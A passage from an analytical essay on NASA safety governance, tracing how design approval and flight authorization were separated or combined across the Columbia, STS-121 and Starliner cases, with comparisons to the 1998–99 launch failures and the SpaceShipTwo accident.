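On October 7, 2002, a foot-long piece of foam broke off the left ramp and dented the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an in-flight anomaly. The program's control board refused and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. This was the first known foam loss from the ramp that NASA had not classified as an anomaly. An action could stay open during later flights, as this one did. Its original deadline of December 5 was already after the next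 planned launch, and managers then postponed it until after Columbia's mission.

At the next readiness review, on October 31, the tank project's manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, that the design and manufacturing process had not changed, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The board found that the ramp's design had changed and that the workers' experience did not make further losses less likely. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area again, but its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam.

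NASA's head of safety questioned the argument. The participants eventually changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk" and signed the flight certificate. Unlike the Level I officials who cleared Challenger, they had heard about the most recent sign of trouble. But they had no engineering analysis of what foam could do to the orbiter, so better reporting alone would not have helped them much.

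The documents for Columbia's readiness review contain no discussion of the October foam loss. NASA's rules did not require any, because the loss was classified only as an action. Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and the ramp shed foam again. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up the October reasoning and called it "lousy". Engineers asked for pictures of the possible damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to try to prove a danger without the evidence they needed. Their computer model was designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam.

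The schedule probably influenced the October decisions. A long delay to the next flight would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and threatened the planned launch of a station module on February 19, 2004. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called it the normalization of deviance. It starts when hardware does something the approved design rules out. Engineers study the problem and find some remaining safety margin, and managers approve another flight. If the shuttle returns safely, managers at the next review compare any new damage with earlier damage instead of with the original requirement, and treat it as normal if the two look similar.

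In this way, a series of flight decisions can change what a design approval allows without anyone reopening it. NASA had approved the joint on the basis that gas would not reach the rings, but by 1984 it was flying the joint on the basis that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches. In its briefings, NASA called the erosion "acceptable" in March of that year, "allowable" in September and "within experience base" a year later. The foam requirement changed just as informally, from allowing no debris to allowing roughly the usual amount.

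Safe flights are weak evidence against a rare failure. Suppose a flaw gives each flight a 1 in 50 chance of destroying the shuttle. The chance that the first 24 flights all return is then 0.98^24, or about 62 percent. The 24 successes before Challenger were therefore compatible with a very dangerous design. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared treating past success as evidence of safety to Russian roulette. Many flights also don't test the flaw. Of the 112 flights that the tank manager cited in 2002, NASA knew at the time of only three with a large loss of foam from the ramp.

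The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA would redo a hazard analysis if it changed a design or replaced a component, but had no process for updating one after an anomaly in flight. Foam losses could therefore repeatedly contradict the analysis without triggering a new one. The board counted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and NASA had left more than a third of them unreviewed for ten years.

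Vaughan and the Rogers Commission disagree about how much the managers were to blame. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that the accident was predictable and that managers had failed to prevent it. Vaughan examined three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and concluded that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). If she is right, stricter obedience to the existing rules would not have saved Challenger.

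In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. He argued that Challenger flew because managers used their authority to overrule engineers. The testimony partly supports both views. Boisjoly, who fought the launch, said he had been comfortable with earlier flights under conditions the engineers had seen before. But Ray had objected to the joint since 1977, and by December 1985 Thiokol's Robert Ebeling believed the company should stop shipping motors. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers did not see launching in freezing weather as normal, and their managers overruled them. Vaughan's mechanism explains the years of flights with damaged rings better than it explains the final decision. It also fits the foam history well, but Vaughan worked with the Columbia board, so the board's use of the idea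 is not independent confirmation.

### The Columbia board's remedy

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centers still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. In 2002, a task force on the shuttle's future proposed giving an independent safety body one of "three keys" to each flight certificate, with NASA and the operating contractor holding the others. The Columbia board considered this proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch.

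A third key would have added independence to operational authorization only. The board's recommendation 7.5-1 covered the design as well. It called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, that would identify and control hazards throughout the shuttle's life. At a minimum, the authority would:

- develop and maintain technical standards for all parts of the shuttle program;
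- be the only body able to waive those standards;
- analyze trends and risks, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise;
- own the systems for analyzing possible failures and reporting hazards;
- analyze hazards across the whole shuttle;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- independently verify that a shuttle is ready for launch;
- approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle, which the board wanted before any flights after 2010.

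NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's costs or schedule.

The recommendation separates technical judgment from cost and schedule, but it does not separate design approval from operational authorization. The same authority would own the requirements, grant the waivers and verify launch readiness. (NASA later adopted the idea in a modified form, the technical authority that now takes part in both decisions.)

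The accidents support this choice. Mulloy could lift his own launch constraint while he was also responsible for having the boosters ready, and managers with a launch schedule to protect decided that the October foam loss was not an anomaly. Under the board's plan, people without a launch date to meet would have made both decisions. They would also have had authority over the requirement that the hardware was violating, so they could have reopened the design approval themselves. The disadvantage is that the authority would have to judge whether a shuttle was ready to fly under a waiver it had granted, and its staff might be reluctant to admit that they had been wrong.

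## The technical authority, an independent voice in both decisions

NASA created the technical authority because the Columbia board called for independent control of technical requirements and waivers. It has organized the authority in two ways since 2004.

### From individual experts to engineering departments

In late 2004, NASA made its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, the owner of the agency's technical requirements and the only official who could waive them. Earlier chief engineers had advised the administrator, often without much influence. Government Executive's *Risky Business* reported that the shuttle would not fly without Geveden's signature on the flight readiness certificate.

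Geveden delegated his authority to 44 experts, including 29 who could act for him on the shuttle. Each held a warrant for a system, such as the orbiter, or for a discipline, such as thermal analysis. The experts could make decisions without Geveden's consent, and NASA paid for this work from accounts that the programs did not control. In April 2005, about 300 waiver requests still needed a decision before the first flight since the accident, and some people at NASA complained privately about how long the reviews were taking.

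NASA appointed an outside panel to check its response to the Columbia board. In its final summary, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) concluded that the plan for the technical authority matched the board's intent, because the people ruling on waivers were no longer responsible for a program's budget or schedule. But the panel also found continuing resistance inside NASA and said it would take time to see whether the new process could overcome it.

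The warrant system did not last long enough to settle the question. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in 2005, and by 2006 he was moving the authority from individual warrant holders to the engineering departments of NASA's centers. One of the original principles was that the authority "acts as an individual, not an organization". Under Griffin, the department in charge of a discipline also became responsible for the discipline's requirements, and each project had a chief engineer who spoke for the department.

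In *The Role of Governance*, an essay from his time as administrator, Griffin (2013) wrote that he wanted NASA's own engineers to be "clearly responsible and accountable" for their technical work. He kept the technical authority separate from the programs by having two chains of command that met only at the top of the agency. He argued that program managers want to finish on time and within budget, while engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. If both reported to the same manager lower down, one of these aims would always dominate.

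### What the technical authority can refuse

NASA's technical authority has three branches: engineering, safety, and health and medical. The administrator formally delegates all their power to them. In engineering and safety, it generally passes through the directors of the agency's centers. In health, it passes from the chief medical officer to physicians at the centers, because many of the decisions involve medical practice.

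NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, which covers the rules in force around 2008, describes how the engineering branch protected its members. A project's chief engineer was paid from outside the project's budget, and managers in the center's engineering department signed the engineer's performance appraisal. Engineers whose salaries came from the project could not hold technical authority.

The authority's power depended on who had set the requirement in dispute. Suppose NASA required every pressure tank to withstand 1.5 times its working pressure, and a project chose to build its tank to withstand 2 times. The project could later drop the extra margin on its own. But to go below 1.5, it needed a waiver from the technical authority, whose answer was binding unless the project appealed.

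| Decision | Who made it | What someone who disagreed could do |
|---|---|---|
| Waive one of the agency's technical requirements | The technical authority | The project could appeal or withdraw its request |
| Change a requirement the project had set for itself | The project's board | The technical authority could file a dissent |
| Go ahead despite a known risk | The manager entitled to accept that risk | The technical authority could file a dissent |

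If a project's manager and chief engineer could not agree, they jointly took the formal dissent to the next level of both program management and technical authority, and so on up to the administrator. Meanwhile, the manager could proceed "at risk" after informing the next level up in both chains of command.

The engineers had to settle any differences among themselves before giving a project a binding instruction. The project's chief engineer had to present the engineering department's view, not a personal opinion. This gave the instruction more weight, but it also meant a project could receive one firm answer to a question that had divided the experts.

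The current arrangements for accepting risk are clearest in the health branch. NASA (2025) requires two separate agreements before a program can depart from a health requirement. The medical authority must approve the request, and a management official, whose name and role should be recorded in the risk assessment, must accept any added risk. A program's own health officer can grant requests that leave the risk unchanged or reduce it. The agency's chief medical officer decides requests that would increase the risk or that involve serious dangers in areas such as life support or crew survival. The directive took effect in August 2025 and lists an expiry date a year later.

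The health branch takes part throughout a spacecraft's life. Its officers help the program turn NASA's health standards into requirements for a particular vehicle. The chief medical officer must agree before NASA grants the human-rating certification. Before each flight, the program's health officer presents an independent assessment of readiness, and the chief medical officer recommends "go" or "no-go" at the agency's review.

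### STS-121: flying over two objections

The reorganized authority faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121.

The dispute was again about foam on the external tank. On the previous flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece had broken off one of the tank's wind deflectors. NASA removed the deflectors, but engineers were still worried about the 37 ice-frost ramps, blocks of foam over the metal fittings that held pipes and cables to the tank. They had found that cracks could form under the thick foam. The heaviest piece known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away. A piece that size could fatally damage the orbiter if it came off at the worst moment and from the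 worst place.

NASA tried a new ramp design, but a large chunk of it blew off in a wind tunnel. The old design lost only a little foam in a similar test, so managers sent the tank to the launch site with the old ramps. According to Spaceflight Now, O'Connor and Scolese had already opposed that decision.

NASA's engineers rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", the worst category on its risk chart. According to Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, the rating meant that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage at some point in about 100 flights. Wayne Hale, the shuttle program's manager, supported the rating. He said the risk was too high for a program manager to accept alone, so senior management had to decide. Discovery would be the first shuttle to fly with a system formally in this category.

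At the end of the two-day flight readiness review, every board member except O'Connor and Scolese voted to fly. Opposition was wider among the staff. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported dissent from three NASA centers, including Marshall, where engineers predicted that the ramps would lose foam four times during the flight. Marshall's tank project supported the launch on condition that NASA redesign the ramps as soon as possible.

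O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to fix the ramps first. O'Connor worried that foam could make a hole in the heat-resistant tiles, and that the crew might not be able to repair it well enough for re-entry. NASA would then lose the orbiter, but he did not think it would lose the crew, because they could wait on the space station for rescue.

Griffin relied heavily on the same distinction. He argued that falling foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and that this time the crew would inspect the shuttle for damage. In SpaceRef's transcript of the briefing after the review, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), managers said the station could support the extra astronauts for about 82 days. A second shuttle, Atlantis, could launch by August 21, seven weeks after Discovery's planned launch on July 1. Without these options, Griffin said, he would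 have had to think harder about putting a crew on Discovery.

The rescue plan had a serious weakness because Atlantis would have flown with the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change them and that NASA would have to decide whether to take the same risk again. Griffin also mentioned Russian Soyuz capsules as a possible way home. A year earlier, the Return to Flight Task Group had judged the shelter plan workable but warned that using it would certainly end the shuttle program and quite possibly the station program.

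Griffin also disputed the "probable" rating. The shuttle had flown 114 times without a catastrophe caused by these ramps, and he did not believe one was probable in the 16 flights that remained. If "probable" means even odds of such a catastrophe in 100 flights, the risk is about 0.7 percent per flight and 11 percent over 16 or 17 flights, so Griffin was right that a loss was unlikely before the shuttle retired. But at that rate, the chance of no such loss in 114 flights is still 45 percent (0.5^1.14), so the shuttle's record was consistent with the engineers' rating. Earlier flights were also a less exact guide because Discovery was going to fly without the wind deflectors, although tests and analysis suggested that removing them would not make conditions worse for the ramps.

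Griffin had two other reasons to fly. The first was that engineers did not understand why the cracks had not caused larger losses, so a new design might be worse, and cameras on Discovery could supply some of the missing data. The second was the schedule. The shuttle had to retire in 2010, and a delay could force NASA to attempt six flights in the last year. He said the chief engineer and safety chief "are not paid to worry about schedule risk 4 years in the future", but he was.

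### What NASA recorded, and what happened next

O'Connor and Scolese both signed the flight readiness certificate. Each added a handwritten note saying he was "no-go" but did not object to the flight. O'Connor also wrote that he would not appeal, because the agency had already accepted the risk at the right level. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said the agency was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open".

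Griffin later described the case as a successful appeal, in which program managers decided to launch, the technical side appealed, and the dispute came to him. O'Connor, by contrast, said that a dissent at this review would normally have led to another review at a higher level. But Griffin, NASA's most senior official, had attended the review and accepted the risk there, so there was nobody left to appeal to within the agency, and no second group examined the dispute.

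The case also showed how much the meaning of the chief engineer's signature had changed. In 2005, Geveden could reportedly stop a launch by refusing to sign. A year later, Scolese signed but stated that he opposed the launch. Griffin described the views of both technical chiefs as advice, telling reporters that "advisors advise" while the administrator has to decide.

Discovery took off on July 4 and returned safely, though one safe return is little evidence of who was right. Griffin did not criticize the two men when a reporter gave him an opening after the launch, according to Satellite Today's *Shuttle Discovery Launch Doesn’t Resolve All Problems* (2006).

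How the objection was handled is better evidence. The managers who cleared Columbia had reclassified a foam loss so that the next readiness review did not have to address it. In 2006, the program manager put the foam at the top of the risk chart, the technical chiefs stated their objections in writing, and the administrator publicly took responsibility. Hale said that before Columbia, people with doubts would have kept quiet in the meeting and complained in the hall afterwards. He was not a neutral witness, but the written objections support his claim that people now felt able to disagree.

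### How the authority could lose its influence

NASA asked Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues to find measures that would show whether the first version of the authority was working. They studied it while it was still new and published their analysis in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005).

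The team first mapped which part of NASA was responsible for each safety requirement. It then looked for ways in which the authority could fail:

- It could approve something unsafe.
- It could forbid something safe, and so lose support.
- It could take too long to decide.
- It could decide well but have too little effect on what NASA built and flew.

The researchers applied these failures to each part of the organization and listed 250 risks. To find the most important ones, they built a computer simulation of the shuttle program from nine models, covering topics including the launch rate, safety budgets, staff skills, the aging of the shuttles and the authority's own credibility. Changes in one model affected the others. For example, a run of successful launches raised managers' expectations, which increased schedule pressure and drew resources away from safety.

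The team ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the settings for the authority by up to 30 percent from their starting values. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority quickly gained influence and kept risk low for a long time. Its influence then slowly declined because its success led managers to see safety as a solved problem and move resources elsewhere. In the example the researchers describe, a serious incident or accident still happened around month 850, about 70 years into the simulation and far longer than the real shuttle program lasted.

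In the other runs, the authority's influence rose and then collapsed. The decline began when it had too little money, staff or support. Unsolved problems piled up, and overworked experts investigated them less carefully. Their fixes were less effective, which led to more incidents and more work. After accidents, managers gave safety more resources, but by then the experts had lost too much credibility to make much difference. Overwhelmed, they granted many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

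A buildup of waivers was a poor early warning because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier signal, provided that people were reporting problems. The researchers also suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige.

The simulation is more useful for explaining how a shortage of people can turn into a loss of influence than for estimating the real authority's chance of success. That explanation does not depend on the exact percentage. The 75 percent figure depends on the starting values, and the model was built from NASA's plan for the authority and the team's own experience of the agency. The chief engineer's program for the authority paid for part of the research.

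Dulac and colleagues also found that the authority was not fully independent. Warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but they relied on "trusted agents" at the centers, who also worked on the projects under review and so still faced cost and schedule pressure. This problem remained after the 2006 reorganization abolished the warrants. Under the later rules, a project's chief engineer was independent of the project but still depended on detailed analysis by engineers whom the project paid.

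### Independent of the program, but not of NASA

The safety branch never became as independent as the Columbia board wanted. The board had recommended that safety offices at NASA's centers report directly to headquarters. NASA disagreed and kept them under the centers, and the Return to Flight Task Group sympathized with NASA's reasons.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and Congress, saw progress in the early years of the reorganized authority. Its *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) credited Griffin with establishing the new system and described discussions at mission meetings as open and vigorous, with dissent welcome. But the panel worried that some programs were making decisions before they had the necessary data. The panel's praise dates from the shuttle era, before NASA began sending astronauts up in company-designed capsules such as Boeing's Starliner.

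The 2025 health directive keeps the main protection, funding from outside the programs. It also asks medical officers to work closely with the programs and find "acceptable compromise" instead of only checking compliance. The supporting material they use to assess a request to depart from a requirement is supposed to include cost and schedule information. Medical officers need some of this information to judge whether an alternative is practical, but it also brings the program's pressures into a decision NASA wanted to protect from them.

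The NASA Administrator, who may hear the final appeal of a technical objection, is also responsible for the program's success and so has reasons to want the flight to go ahead.

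## Starliner and other cases where the authorizing body did not control the design

NASA controlled the space shuttle's design and also decided when to fly it. But in June 2024, it sent Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule that belonged to Boeing. Five of its thrusters failed as it approached the station, and Wilmore briefly lost full control. The capsule docked, but NASA later sent it home empty. Wilmore and Williams, who had expected to be away for a week or two, returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

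NASA appointed an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight. The team finished its report in November, and NASA released it on February 19, 2026, after blacking out some passages, partly to protect Boeing's commercial information. The Space Review's *We failed them* notes that many of these passages concern the technical causes of the failures. Outsiders can therefore learn more about how managers made decisions than about what happened inside the thrusters.

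### A capsule that belonged to Boeing

In 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. It wanted two different capsules so that one could keep flying if the other had problems. Boeing has had to pay for most of its overruns, which passed $2 billion in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). A fixed-price contract gives a company a financial reason to resist any test it doesn't consider necessary.

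Under the program's "shared accountability", Boeing was responsible for Starliner's design, and NASA was responsible for approving the evidence and authorizing each flight. Aerospace America reported that the 2024 mission was supposed to be the last step before NASA approved the design for routine trips. NASA was therefore putting people aboard partly to find out whether the design was good enough. That is normal for a test flight, but it made what NASA already knew about the capsule especially important.

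John Kennedy, who had worked on the shuttle, Orion and commercial crew programs, warned in *Balancing Public & Private Partnerships for Future Human Spaceflight* (2018) that NASA's knowledge of the companies' designs might be limited. He wrote the paper before Boeing or SpaceX had flown anyone. NASA expected its engineers to endorse the safety of each flight but had not given them the authority to approve the design. At design reviews, they could only submit comments for the company to consider. They had not necessarily watched the tests a company used to show that it met each requirement, and the supporting analyses varied in detail.

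Hazard reports gave the engineers a better chance to force a change, because NASA had to approve the reports. But they came late in the design process. Companies also refused some requests for data, saying the government did not need it.

Kennedy used a 2017 assessment to compare what NASA's engineers checked before flights in different programs. For Orion, which NASA runs in the traditional way, they checked thousands of requirements. For the commercial capsules, they checked hundreds and saw little of the subcontractors' work. They also endorsed only "safety of flight", meaning protection against death or permanent disability, while the company and NASA's program managers were accountable for mission success.

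In the comparison, Kennedy recorded that one of the commercial crew companies struggled with the idea of tracing an anomaly to its root cause and instead addressed the most probable causes. The paper does not name the company, but investigators later found the same practice in the Starliner program.

Kennedy's paper recommended that NASA and the companies selling it flights settle early on who was accountable for what, and that NASA keep a team of engineers who were free of cost and schedule pressure and had the power to influence the design. Kennedy did not want NASA to stop buying these flights. Kennedy also observed that people tend to spread accountability more widely as a launch approaches. Engineers could then have to answer for risks they had lacked the staff or access to study.

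### The thrusters, from ground tests to a crewed launch

Starliner has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which separates before re-entry. Small thrusters on the service module turn the capsule and move it in any direction. Engineers qualify a thruster by testing it in a range of conditions, and that range sets its qualification limits. Before Starliner first flew, tests showed that the thrusters might get hotter than those limits.

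On its first uncrewed flight, in December 2019, Starliner took the wrong time from its rocket when setting its clock. It then fired its thrusters at the wrong times and used so much propellant that it could not reach the station. Ten thrusters also shut down. NASA classified the flight as a high-visibility close call, a formal category for events that could have become serious accidents.

A joint NASA and Boeing team then investigated two software errors and a communications fault. It listed 61 corrective actions for the software, and NASA promised to audit more of Boeing's code and place some of its staff with Boeing's software team. The thruster failures were not among the team's three main subjects, and could easily be seen as a side effect of the wrong clock, which had made the thrusters fire far more than planned. NASA increased its scrutiny of the software, but the next serious failure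 came from the propulsion system.

In August 2021, Boeing had to postpone Starliner's second uncrewed flight because 13 of the capsule's 24 oxidizer valves had stuck shut. When the flight took place in May 2022, Starliner reached the International Space Station, but three thrusters at the rear of the service module failed.

In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to NASA's staff, NASA administrator Isaacman (2026) criticized the investigations of both flights. They had often stopped at the direct cause, and people had then applied a fix or accepted the anomaly as unexplained. Some diagnoses were wrong.

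NASA accepted the risk of thruster trouble on Starliner's crewed flight. The 2026 investigators wrote that it did so without solving the underlying heat problem, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks."

A lack of information only partly explains NASA's decision to fly a crew on Starliner. NASA knew that heat could exceed the thrusters' limits but didn't fully understand how that would affect them in flight. It could have demanded an answer before putting people aboard, but it accepted the risk, much as it had accepted damaged O-rings on the shuttle.

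Another flaw is a clearer case of missing knowledge. NASA required Starliner to be able to perform its deorbit burn, the engine firing that brings it back to Earth, even after two failures. The propulsion system had never met this requirement. According to SpaceQ (2026), which reproduced many of the investigators' findings, the flaw dated from early development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch. Boeing had owned the design throughout, so its familiarity with the capsule did not guarantee that it would find the flaw either.

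The launch schedule left little room for a long series of thruster tests. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, a planned launch was no more than six months away. Isaacman counted more than 30 scheduled launch attempts and wrote that these had caused schedule pressure and "decision fatigue". The investigators found that always being close to a launch had also restricted the work to reduce risk. Witnesses described a belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

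### The decision to dock

As Starliner neared the station on June 6, 2024, its fault-detection software shut down five thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over where it pointed. The investigators' most probable explanation was that oxidizer had partly vaporized in the propellant system and that Teflon parts in the valves had deformed, restricting its flow. The guidance system had also been firing the thrusters heavily.

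The crew and controllers recovered four of the five thrusters and docked. The investigators approved of the decision to continue because backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth at once, could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts in greater danger. Isaacman also praised the controllers for challenging the flight rules when the situation called for it.

The failure also exposed a weakness in Kennedy's distinction between safety and mission success. A capsule that can't dock has failed its mission, but that need not harm anyone. However, Charlie Precourt, a former shuttle commander on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, said that if the thrusters had not partly recovered, the crew might have been unable to control the capsule either to dock or to return to Earth. Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*,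 quoted him as saying this could have killed the crew. Engineers who were supposed to judge only safety therefore needed to know how reliably the thrusters could perform the mission.

### Who owned the risk in orbit

Once Starliner had docked, NASA had time to study the thrusters and decide how to bring the astronauts home. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, whose members watched much of this process, described confusion over who was in charge. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), NASA and Boeing had to clarify, while the problem was still unfolding, who had authority over key safety decisions. A management team led by Boeing assessed the data, and then a control board led by NASA asked for more analysis. The panel found the relationship between the two groups ambiguous.

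The panel also found it unclear how a backup requirement for the crew module's thrusters came to be waived, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. In September, one of those thrusters failed as the empty capsule was returning to Earth, leaving only one to control that direction of movement. The investigators wrote that losing that one too would have meant the loss of any crew aboard.

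Before the flight, the panel had asked NASA's leaders whether everyone understood who was responsible for managing risk, and they had said yes. The panel later warned that decisions about risk could pass to contractors without anyone intending it, and that contractors' interests might differ from NASA's.

The panel later attributed part of the confusion to NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a high-visibility close call. Either declaration would have put the agency's safety office in charge of the investigation. NASA had declared a close call after the uncrewed 2019 flight, but not after two astronauts temporarily lost control of their spacecraft. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the decision, and that the Commercial Crew Program had at first investigated itself. When NASA released the report in 2026, it reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its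 most serious category.

In its 2025 report, the panel recommended that NASA require a prompt declaration after any event that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. It also criticized the "services contract" mentality behind the program. SpaceQ quotes the panel as finding that this culture was sometimes at odds with NASA's responsibility for managing the risks of a spacecraft still in development. The panel recommended that future contracts give the agency as much technical insight and oversight as that responsibility requires.

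### Who had to prove what

In the summer of 2024, NASA and Boeing staff also disagreed about what they were trying to prove. Precourt described two approaches. One was to work toward proving that Starliner was safe for the crew's return. The other was to rule it out and plan on another spacecraft unless engineers could ensure that the thruster failures would not recur. He thought the second was right but said many people believed NASA was following the first.

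The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal of the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch. One interviewee compared arguing the opposing side to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. The mission management team published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting to avoid missing the decision on how the crew would return.

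Distrust made the technical disagreement worse. NASA teams outside the Commercial Crew Program felt excluded from critical decisions, while people in the program felt overwhelmed by outside input. The investigators found that selective data sharing deepened the distrust between NASA and Boeing.

The safety panel's 2024 report is much more favorable. It praised NASA for demanding proof that the return would be safe, rather than requiring dissenters to prove it unsafe, and judged that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice. The final decision fits this account. In August, NASA decided to keep Wilmore and Williams on the station because it could not quantify the risk of more thruster failures. But the panel had seen the process partly through formal readiness reviews, while the interviewees described months of working meetings. Their memories of a bitter dispute may be selective,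 but Precourt's later criticism supports them. NASA probably put the burden of proof in the right place at the end, after a summer in which many of its staff thought it had not.

Refusing was also unusually easy for NASA because the station had room for two more people and a SpaceX Dragon capsule could bring them home. If no other spacecraft had been available, refusing to let the crew return on Starliner would have stranded them, and the same doubts about its thrusters might not have been enough for NASA to refuse.

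### Three root causes and a counterexample

The investigators identified three root causes, all of them organizational:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the program, which left it without enough data and knowledge to accept the capsule as a service.
- Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making all the parts function together, was inadequate during the design phase. As a result, thrusters operated outside their qualification limits.
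- The Commercial Crew Program's desire for two successful companies led it to accept greater risk.

The first cause supports Kennedy's warning, but the third is about motive. More data would not have removed NASA's wish for Starliner to succeed. That wish was reasonable, since having capsules from two companies let NASA bring the astronauts home on the other one. But it also gave NASA its own reason to authorize the flight, even though it had not designed the capsule.

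The report includes 61 recommendations on hardware, organization and culture, which are separate from the 61 software actions from 2020. Boeing did not dispute the findings. In a statement quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), it thanked NASA for the investigation and said it had made "substantial progress on corrective actions" and "significant cultural changes" since the flight. It remained committed to NASA's plan for two companies. The statement did not address Isaacman's criticism of leadership.

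Isaacman placed much of the blame on his own agency, NASA, which had accepted Starliner and launched the crew. He became administrator in December 2025, so he was judging other people's decisions, and some of the harshest language comes from his letter. The investigators had finished their report the month before he took office.

SpaceX's Crew Dragon is the best reason not to blame Starliner's failures on the division of responsibility alone. SpaceX also owned its design and worked under a fixed-price contract with the same NASA program, yet it flew its first crew in 2020 and now carries astronauts routinely. In its 2024 report, the safety panel called SpaceX "very thorough and open with NASA on all anomalies", whereas the investigators found selective sharing on Starliner. An authorizing body may be able to manage without owning a design if the owner tells it what goes wrong. But two companies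 are too few to establish this, and SpaceX also had the advantage of years of flying cargo capsules to the station.

Starliner still lacks approval for regular crewed missions. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing were still working out what would be acceptable for the next uncrewed flight (Spaceflight Now, 2026). That flight is planned for January 2027 and will carry cargo in the crew module that Wilmore and Williams used (Emily B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). Astronauts will have to wait until 2028 because of further safety redesigns (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule*, 2026). NASA has said it does not know when it will grant the human-rating certification (Wall, *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*, 2026).

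### The launch failures of 1998 and 1999

Kennedy's warning drew on an earlier case in which the US government had reduced its technical role. Between August 1998 and May 1999, three Titan IV and two Delta III rockets failed, out of 25 launches. The failures followed a change in how the government bought launches and sharp cuts in its engineering involvement and oversight. The president asked the secretary of defense to find out what had gone wrong, and the resulting Broad Area Review finished in November 1999.

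Kennedy's summary of the review lists deficiencies in design and process engineering and a gradual decline in risk management. The reviewers said the government needed clear authority and accountability, engineers with enough expertise, and a clear view of every change to a rocket, but they did not ask it to take over the design. They also wanted a "third set of eyes" to confirm that the contractor and the government's program office had done their work properly and to assess the main risks independently.

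Bad luck probably doesn't explain the failures. If each launch had a 5 percent chance of failing, five or more failures in 25 launches would happen less than 1 percent of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because people picked this period after noticing the cluster.

The effect of the cuts in oversight is harder to judge, because the government had changed its buying strategy at about the same time and some of the rockets were near the end of their service. The Delta III was a new commercial rocket, and its two failures came on its first two flights, both carrying private communications satellites. A shortage of government engineers is a more plausible cause of the Titan failures than of the Delta III failures. For the Titans, the review supports Kennedy's argument that a customer can lose the knowledge it needs to judge a supplier's work, but it can't show how many failures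 more government engineers would have prevented.

### SpaceShipTwo: permission to fly without certification

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that Scaled Composites built and tested for Virgin Galactic, a space tourism company. It broke apart over California's Mojave Desert on October 31, 2014, killing the copilot, Michael Alsbury, and seriously injuring the pilot, Peter Siebold.

The Federal Aviation Administration had authorized the test flights with an experimental permit but had not certified the vehicle as it would an airliner. Its job was to protect other aircraft and people and property on the ground. Congress had largely barred it from setting design rules to protect the people on board. The agency could therefore decide that a flight posed an acceptable danger to the public without deciding whether the vehicle was safe for its pilots.

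SpaceShipTwo had a movable tail, called a feather, that swung upward to slow and steady the vehicle as it fell back into the atmosphere. The pilots were supposed to unlock the feather during the climb, after reaching 1.4 times the speed of sound. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked it at about 0.8 times the speed of sound. Aerodynamic forces pushed the tail up while the rocket was still firing, and the vehicle broke apart.

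In its 2015 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed Scaled for failing to protect against a single human error that could destroy the vehicle. The company's hazard analysis had not considered that a pilot might unlock the feather too early.

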